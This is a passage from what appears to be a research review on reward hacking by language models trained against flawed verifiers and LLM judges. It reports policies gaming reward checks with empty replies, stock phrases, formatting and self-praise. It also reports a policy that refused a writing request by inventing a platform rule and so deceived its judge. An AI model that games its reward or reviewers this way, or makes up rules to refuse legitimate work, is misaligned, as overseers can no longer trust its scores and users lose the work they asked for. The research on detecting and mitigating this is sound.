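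Random keys did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When each key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the policy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, possibly because answers matched such keys only by luck. A single lucky answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so the rare updates would have been large and nearly meaningless.

Zhu and Kang say they found no safe level of noise, whereas Plesner and colleagues saw little loss when they flipped the rewards of up to 15% of groups. The findings are compatible because the random flips changed on every pass, while a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer each time. "Destructive" is also a strong word for the lower noise levels, since wrong answer keys on 10% of problems lowered scores by only 1.5 points.

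When half of the answer keys were wrong, none of five modified training algorithms did consistently better than plain GRPO. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, but that rate is an average and doesn't show which problems have wrong keys.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the answer keys for 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set. So persistent errors can harm large models as well as small ones, and the errors don't have to be artificial. An LLM judge that misunderstands a prompt in the same way on every pass could do similar harm, though they did not train with one.

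### Errors that depend on the pair

Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones at the same rate. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes experiments that trained simulated robots to move. In each run, a program compared pairs of short movement sequences, a reward model learned from its verdicts, and the policy learned from the reward model. The researchers reversed a fixed share of the verdicts, either at random or on pairs with a certain property. The learning method included a filter for suspicious verdicts, designed with random errors in mind.

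The table gives the average true reward over five runs with 30% of verdicts reversed.

| Which verdicts were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differed greatly in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored about equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three kinds of systematic error did less harm than random errors for the two-legged Walker, but more harm for the other two robots. The runs varied so widely that some of these differences may be due to chance. Errors that combined two of the properties were generally the hardest to cope with.

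In the same work, Li and colleagues used image-reading models as judges, without planting any errors. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, the smallest judge was wrong on 45.8% of pairs. The policy still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). They attribute this to most of the mistakes being on nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. However, a larger judge that was wrong on only 7% of pairs led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random errors. The larger judges were run only once, so the comparison is weak evidence.

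GRPO offers less protection against mistakes on close pairs, because its rescaling can turn even a slight preference into a full-sized update. If that preference follows a feature such as length, repeated updates push the model further toward that feature.

### Using a trusted check some of the time

If a correct check exists but is impractical to run on every answer, a developer might use it on some training steps and the error-prone verifier on the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic task. Using the correct check on every tenth step turned most of the plateaus into delays. When the trigger was "python", this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a correct check on every second step.

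The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The cheap verifier then accepted everything, so it produced no updates, and the policies learned only from the trusted steps. If so, the cheap verifier contributes little once the policies have found the trigger, and training on the trusted steps alone might work nearly as well.

The two schedules also differ in cost. Over 500 steps with 256 answers each, checking every tenth step requires 12,800 trusted verdicts, and checking every second step requires 64,000. Paying human experts for the first might be affordable on a narrow task, but the second rarely would be.

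Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had earlier shown in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) why some trusted information is necessary. They asked how well any learner can do if the reward it observes may be false in some situations. In one of their examples, a boat-racing program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

When the errors depend on the answer, a learner can do very poorly without further assumptions. For any world with a certain true reward, there is another in which good and bad situations trade places and a different pattern of errors produces exactly the same observed rewards. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case loss, compared with a learner that is given the true rewards, is at least half the largest possible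 loss.

Limiting the number of errors doesn't solve the problem. In the worst case, a learner can lose 99% of the reward it could have had when only two of 100 situations have false rewards, because the situation with the highest observed reward may be one of those two. Even a learner that knows some rewards may be false can fail this badly if it has no way to find out which ones are.

A second view of the same situation does help. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can work out the true rewards if it observes each one from a source known to be reliable. It can also work them out by majority vote if it observes each one from more than 2*q* sources, of which at most *q* are unreliable. By analogy, five judges would be enough if no more than two were ever wrong about the same answer. Kohli's nine judges didn't meet that kind of condition, because all nine chose the same wrong label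 on 29 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

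## What happened when models were trained against judges that hold the correct answer?

Egashira and colleagues deliberately put errors in their verifier, but policies have also found unintended errors in judges. In the cases below, this happened even though the judge had the easy task of checking whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer it was given. Researchers could therefore easily check the judge's verdicts.

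Developers use a judge to compare answers with the answer key because simple programs reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. For example, 45° failed when the answer key had π/4. On general science questions, the programs rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

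### A more accurate judge that trained worse policies

Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. A program checked every answer, and a judge checked only the ones the program rejected. The judge could accept right answers that the program had rejected by mistake, but it could also accept wrong ones.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests after GRPO training with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the judge, compared with 55.0% after training with the program alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model judge becomes very important when answers are harder to check, so returning to rule-based checking isn't always a good option.

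The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They compared the two versions on a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected. The share of correct answers that the judge accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. However, policies trained with the fine-tuned judge performed worse than those trained with the original. The table gives test scores for three training sets, two in mathematics and one in science. General-verifier is a judge of the same size that another team had fine-tuned.

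| Checker during training | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Program alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Program and original judge | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Program and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Program and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores understate the damage because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. To track the true reward, Huang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o compare them with the reference answers. On DeepScaleR, the judge reward closely matched the GPT-4o score for about 450 steps. The judge reward then jumped, and by the end of the run the GPT-4o score had fallen steeply. The two diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and about step 200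 on the science questions.

The judge had started to accept answers that were just a single character or a long run of meaningless text. The paper doesn't trace how the policy first found them, but chance would have been enough. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 questions per batch, so even a very rare kind of answer would eventually appear. When the judge accepted only that answer of the eight, GRPO reinforced it strongly.

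It is less clear why the policy did not exploit the original judge. The researchers tested both versions with planted wrong answers to 471 problems. The original judge accepted 23.6% of nearly empty answers and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, which is not a large difference. The fine-tuned judge accepted less gibberish, 10.6% against 20.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge, but the same policy exploited the fine-tuned one with much the same tricks. Fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the judges' instructions also differed. In the planted-answer tests, the fine-tuned judge was given the question, while the original was given only the two answers and told to reject nonsense.

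A third judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of planted answer. In a training run on DeepScaleR, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's score on a hard mathematics competition was still at its highest at step 550. Huang and colleagues recommend such judges. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run that ended only about 100 steps after the other judge had failed. xVerify-3B is also twice as large as the judge that failed and was trained on different data.

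### A collapse onto empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete failure. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The policy was trained on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO that also makes rewarded answers more likely.

During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its distance from the starting model rose sharply. The answers contained only stock phrases that introduce a worked solution, with no solution after them. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the policy's answers were the same phrase. The judge was given the correct answers, yet it marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

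The policy probably found this exploit easily. A policy that writes out its reasoning already begins many answers with such a phrase, so it only has to stop early once or twice for the reward to start reinforcing stopping. If a real attempt is right half the time and the judge makes no other mistakes, the attempt earns 0.5 on average, while the phrase alone earns 0.9. The failure was easy to spot because the answers were very short and contained no result.

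Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tested other judges on five sets of questions, using ten content-free replies, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted these replies. The last column shows how closely the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement). Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B are versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to compare answers with reference answers.

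| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one test set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
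| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o did, so a developer who checked only ordinary answers would have had no warning. The highest rate may matter more than the average, because a policy can exploit a single reply that works.

GPT-4o's rate also matters for the runs by Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as their trusted check. It had agreed very well with people there, but that agreement was measured on ordinary answers. If it also accepted some nonsense answers from the policy, the true reward fell even further than their curves show.

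### A formatting habit in one run of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure that was harder to see and was found by accident. Su was using GRPO to train four models on four mixtures of data. One mixture contained only factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. GPT-4o also graded the models on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which none of them had trained on.

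Around step 400, the SimpleQA score of one model, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs. Su became suspicious because such a large gain on questions outside the training data came suddenly rather than gradually.

As an independent measure, Su took the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and searched them for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers had a match, compared with 8.0% before training, so the model had learned no facts. Of the answers marked correct, 85% had no match. Su's summary gives 6.7% as the share among answers marked correct, but the detailed table shows that it is the share of all answers. Su doesn't explain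 why GPT-4o marked only 31.3% of this final sample correct when the training curve had reached about 95%.

A word search can miss a right answer that is worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many to explain this gap. Su also had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time, so the judge's error was systematic rather than random.

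The model had learned to write long answers with headings, bold text, lists and a section of supposed background facts. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether this style alone could raise the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and its HotpotQA score from 24.0% to 31.3%.

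This is good evidence that the judge rewards formatting, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-4o has far more factual knowledge than a 4B model and may have corrected some answers as it reformatted them, and Su doesn't report a word search on the reformatted answers. For the model that had exploited the judge, reformatting lowered the score by 4 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 10 on SimpleQA, almost as much as for the other models. Su writes that reformatting barely moved this model's score, which is true only on HotpotQA. When a newer model did the reformatting, the score fell slightly on both sets while the other models gained 12 to 17 points, which fits Su's account better.

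Su doesn't explain why the other runs stayed normal. Four of them trained only on mathematics, so GPT-4o's verdicts never affected their reward. In eight more, HotpotQA supplied only 40% or 45% of the questions, which gave the style fewer chances to spread. The other three trained larger models on HotpotQA alone. These models may have used the style less often at first, or mostly in answers that were right anyway, which would have given it a different conditional advantage. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly estimates the risk from an exploit by combining how often the judge accepts it with how often the policy produces it before training.

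Chance alone may explain the difference between the models in Su's sweep. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) in which ten runs on mathematics problems used the same policy and judge and differed only in their random seed. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Su's sweep had only one run per model, so it can't show that the three larger models were any safer.

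After this run, Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line request for a single word and set the temperature to zero. Many later runs showed no reward hacking, but only one run in 16 had failed with the old instructions. At that rate, 20 more runs would have about a 27% chance of all looking normal even if the new instructions made no difference.

### Do only weak judges fail this way?

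Some evidence suggests that a better judge would make fewer of these mistakes. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned had only 1.5 billion parameters. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, training against a 4B judge produced a much worse policy than training against a 30B judge. In the table above, o1 accepted fewer empty replies than any other general model.

But a judge's size alone explains little. The judge in the collapsed run was ten times larger than the policy. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5B, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and climbed again at 32B and 72B. The 0.5B model is no use as a judge because it hardly agreed with people (its kappa was 0.10), so the 7B and 14B models are the best choices in this family.

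Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their planted answers on average, compared with 66.8% of the empty replies in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' study. The judge's instructions probably account for much of the difference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed the judge the question, the policy's reply and the reference, whereas Huang and colleagues left out the question. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues also left it out, the judge's false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of mathematics problems and from 87.6% to zero on another.

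Zhao, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference, and accepts the policy's reply without properly checking it. This would explain why leaving out the question helps and why more capable models can do worse. However, leaving out the question works well only when answers are short and definite. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

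Using more computation per verdict didn't reliably help either. When the judges reasoned step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Specialised training can also make a large judge easier to fool. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which has extra training in mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the planted answers, ten times as many as the general model of the same size did.

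The training method matters as well as the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes runs on school mathematics with a 1.5B judge that held the correct answer. Without any restraint, the policy soon exploited the judge. A penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the worst exploitation, and a penalty on large gradients (the quantities that determine each update) gave better final results. The study found that a weaker judge with the gradient penalty did as well as a stronger judge without it. Huang and colleagues had used no drift penalty, and the run by Zhao, Liu and colleagues failed despite a small one.

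An imperfect judge can also be harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4B-parameter policy against several flawed verifiers and scored every answer with an exact checker as well. One of the verifiers, an LLM judge, did no damage because its errors did not change how the answers ranked.

The objection is therefore only partly right. A better judge usually makes fewer mistakes, but a model trained against GPT-4o, one of the better judges in these tests, still learned to write nicely formatted wrong answers. All the named judges are from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may well reject an empty reply every time, but that would not protect them from subtler exploits like the one Su found.

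### Retraining a judge on its known false positives

Developers can train a judge to reject the kinds of replies they know fool it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary verdicts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the content-free replies.

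The fragments account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same model on the same 160,000 verdicts but without the fragments, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Most of the average improvement therefore came from ordinary training in comparing answers. The fragments helped more with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They didn't make the judge too strict, since its agreement with people was 0.90, almost the same as Multi-sub RM's.

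This fine-tuning made the judge harder to fool, while in the DeepScaleR runs fine-tuning seemed to make the judge easier to fool. One difference is that Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM, like xVerify, answer only yes or no, while the judge that failed wrote out its reasoning first. The untuned Qwen2.5-72B also answered only yes or no when it accepted two thirds of the empty replies, so a short answer alone isn't enough to make a judge hard to fool.

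Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested their retrained judges only on fixed replies and never trained a policy against them. The ten test replies weren't in the training data, but most were similar to replies that were. The researchers say that phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a judge, and leave this to future work.

*AdvJudge-Zero* tested a retrained judge during GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, retraining on known exploits cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, probably because the collapsed runs had pushed up the average. These results are strong, but they come from a single pair of policy and judge. When the researchers searched for exploits again, they found new ones that the retrained judges accepted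 8.75% to 31% of the time.

The number of errors a repair removes is also a poor guide to how much it will help, because removing an error does little good if the policy would never have encountered it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two repairs that removed the same number of a verifier's errors, and the true accuracy of the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points.

Sometimes a separate check is simpler than retraining. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares an agent's actions with a set of correct ones and uses an LLM judge for the parts that can't be matched exactly. During training on search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers added a general check on the style of the output, and the exploit stopped.

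Both remedies address exploits that someone has already noticed. *Cooper* (2025) instead gives a reward model the reference answer and keeps updating the model on the policy's latest answers during training. These updates need correct labels, but an automatic labeller may mislabel answers that use a new exploit.

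## What happened when models were trained against judges with no correct answer to check?

The judges in the last section only had to compare an answer with a reference. Most open-ended tasks have no reference, so the judge relies on a rubric, a source text or its own preference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that judging is harder without an answer key. It tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells, and 20.4% of the answers were right. Without the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%.

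Researchers could count those mistakes because the questions have definite answers. In most of the experiments below, the final check is another language model.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reward models. They chose one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the true reward. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores on about 164,000 answers, then used these smaller models as judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies with GRPO.

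Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and their training had two stages. They learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, and then practised with GRPO. If the gold judge's score was *s* and the small judge gave *ŝ*, the small judge earned

1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81,

so an error of one point cost it almost nothing and an error of nine points cost everything. The second stage mainly taught the judges to stop producing malformed output.

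Training with judges that gave a score directly failed in the way Gao and colleagues had described. Most policies eventually got the full 9 from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues also gave the 14B judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each prompt, but the policies still exploited the 14B judge.

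Training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The policies again got close to the maximum score from the judge they trained with, but this time their scores from the gold judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### How the policies earned high scores from the gold judge

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, the judge accepted the invented ban as real, and it gave the refusal a 9. The policy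 used the same strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected.

The researchers had seen similar tricks in early trials, so the judge's instructions already included a rule and special formatting to guard against them. They tried several further changes aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, behind only OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% among the models listed, but just 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. That policy wrote extra requirements into its own answers, and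 GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's and mark down the other answer. The trick transferred less well for the policies that started from Qwen models, which scored lower on Arena-Hard.

The table shows how closely five of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold judge's scores had changed by the end of policy training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
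|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Scores from the gold judge rose only when the small judge had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that learned from explanations averaging 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than one that learned from explanations averaging 200. Neither worked as well as the judge whose explanations averaged 982 tokens. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that detailed supervision matters when training a judge.

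Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a small judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. A policy that learns to deceive the small judge would then probably deceive the gold judge too, whereas tricks that work on a judge without that training are more likely to be specific to it. If so, reward hacking was still as likely with the copied reasoning, but the gold judge couldn't detect it.

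### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the judge gave one overall score, so it's hard to tell which part of an answer earned the credit. A rubric lets researchers trace a scoring error to a particular criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate two faults that let bad answers score highly. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

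Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On the model's answers to medical questions before GRPO training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

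Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14B and 32B showed the same rise with the weak judge.

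These percentages cover only part of the credit the policy received, and they could rise without any new exploitation. Suppose that in every 25 steps, random changes in the answers and verdicts produce 20 new credits, 65% of them wrong, and real improvement produces another 20, 13% of them wrong. Overall, 39% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy then stops improving, only the random changes still produce new credits, and the wrong share rises to 65%.

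Other evidence makes this unlikely to explain the whole rise. The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, so the total undeserved credit must have grown. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 by the end and was still improving. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures might change with another seed.

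They also had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that named a drug but not the dose. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on criteria whose required information or action is missing from the answer.

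Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare the average log-probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' reward didn't indicate when to stop. This test probably can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself prompted with that same rubric.

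### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

The researchers looked for faults in the rubric by having the panel compare the policy's answers from before and after it was trained against the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so a lack of ability in the judge can't explain the reversal.

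On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain why, since criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

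Even a perfect judge would reward this behaviour. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a fact and one that forbids false claims, so an answer loses the same 0.1 whether it makes one false claim or several. A short answer with three of the facts and no false claims scores 0.4, while a long one with six of the facts and several false claims scores 0.6, so GRPO reinforces the long answer.

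Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. It dropped by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model when the panel had no rubric.

The panel's preference without a rubric might itself reflect a bias, such as one against long answers. That bias seems somewhat less likely because most judges in static tests favoured longer answers or had no strong preference. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the trained policies' answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, which the researchers measured with separate criteria from physicians. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of this loss, which suggests that length explains little of it.

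The researchers recovered a third of the loss by changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording any of them. They grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. In one of their examples, an answer to a medical emergency advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. With a plain sum, the policy could make up for such a fault by meeting easier criteria.

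### Answers that have to follow a source

Even when a judge can check an answer against a source text, a narrow check can reward the wrong thing. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied policies that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, and the policies learned to copy sentences from the passages. A checker is right to accept a copied sentence, since the passage supports it, but faithfulness doesn't measure whether the sentence helps answer the question.

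The obvious remedies replaced one problem with another. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions, and its other answers became shorter and had less content. A penalty for copying led the policy to refuse most questions. The researchers propose giving credit only for sentences that the policy writes itself.

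Combining several requirements in one reward may reduce the reward a model gets for copying or refusing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that rewards both faithfulness to a long document and following the user's request. A copied passage or a refusal would usually fail the second requirement. Beam's developers also warn that judges become less reliable as the document gets longer, and they added a second set of long-document tasks whose answers a database query can verify.

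### Judges with a planted preference

In all these runs, the researchers had to work out afterwards what the policy had exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the fault themselves, much as Egashira and colleagues did with arithmetic. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy looked for a particular feature, and an answer that had it received a bonus of 0.5:

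judge reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The training program recorded the two parts separately, so the researchers could see when the bonus began to replace real improvement.

The researchers tested four features: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise in the answer, and a fixed layout. They ran each feature once on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and once on health (HealthBench), with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit blessings in instruction following or the fixed layout in health, and they think these were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

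The table shows the six runs. Hacking began at the step where the size of the bonus and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds. That step depends somewhat on the thresholds, and for the layout run it could be anywhere from 301 to 443. The test scores come from IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health. Policies trained without a planted preference scored 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench.

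| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Agent's estimate | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 27.3 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 23.7 |

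The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones had it, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7), or 0.58. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, which makes sense because the rubric score favored answers without them. But six runs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the two lowest ratios are both for self-praise.

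Self-praise took over only after more than 450 steps and did the most damage, which should worry developers. It was more common in bad answers, and in the arithmetic experiments, rare phrases that mostly appeared in bad answers usually faded. The form of the reward may explain the difference. A right answer in the arithmetic task already earned full reward, so adding the phrase gained nothing. When a bonus is added to a graded score, a good answer with self-praise always scores higher than the same answer without it, so the incentive never goes away.

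Once hacking had begun, a larger bonus did not make it spread faster. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the layout's difficulty, since Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO's rescaling may also contribute, because the size of the bonus doesn't change the update when the answers in a group have equal rubric scores.

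The researchers then built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs, and tested whether it could find the hacking from the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, without seeing the two parts of the reward. By comparing early answers with late ones, it flagged all six runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three runs. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each judge also had only one planted fault, while a real judge has many.

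### What counts as the true reward?

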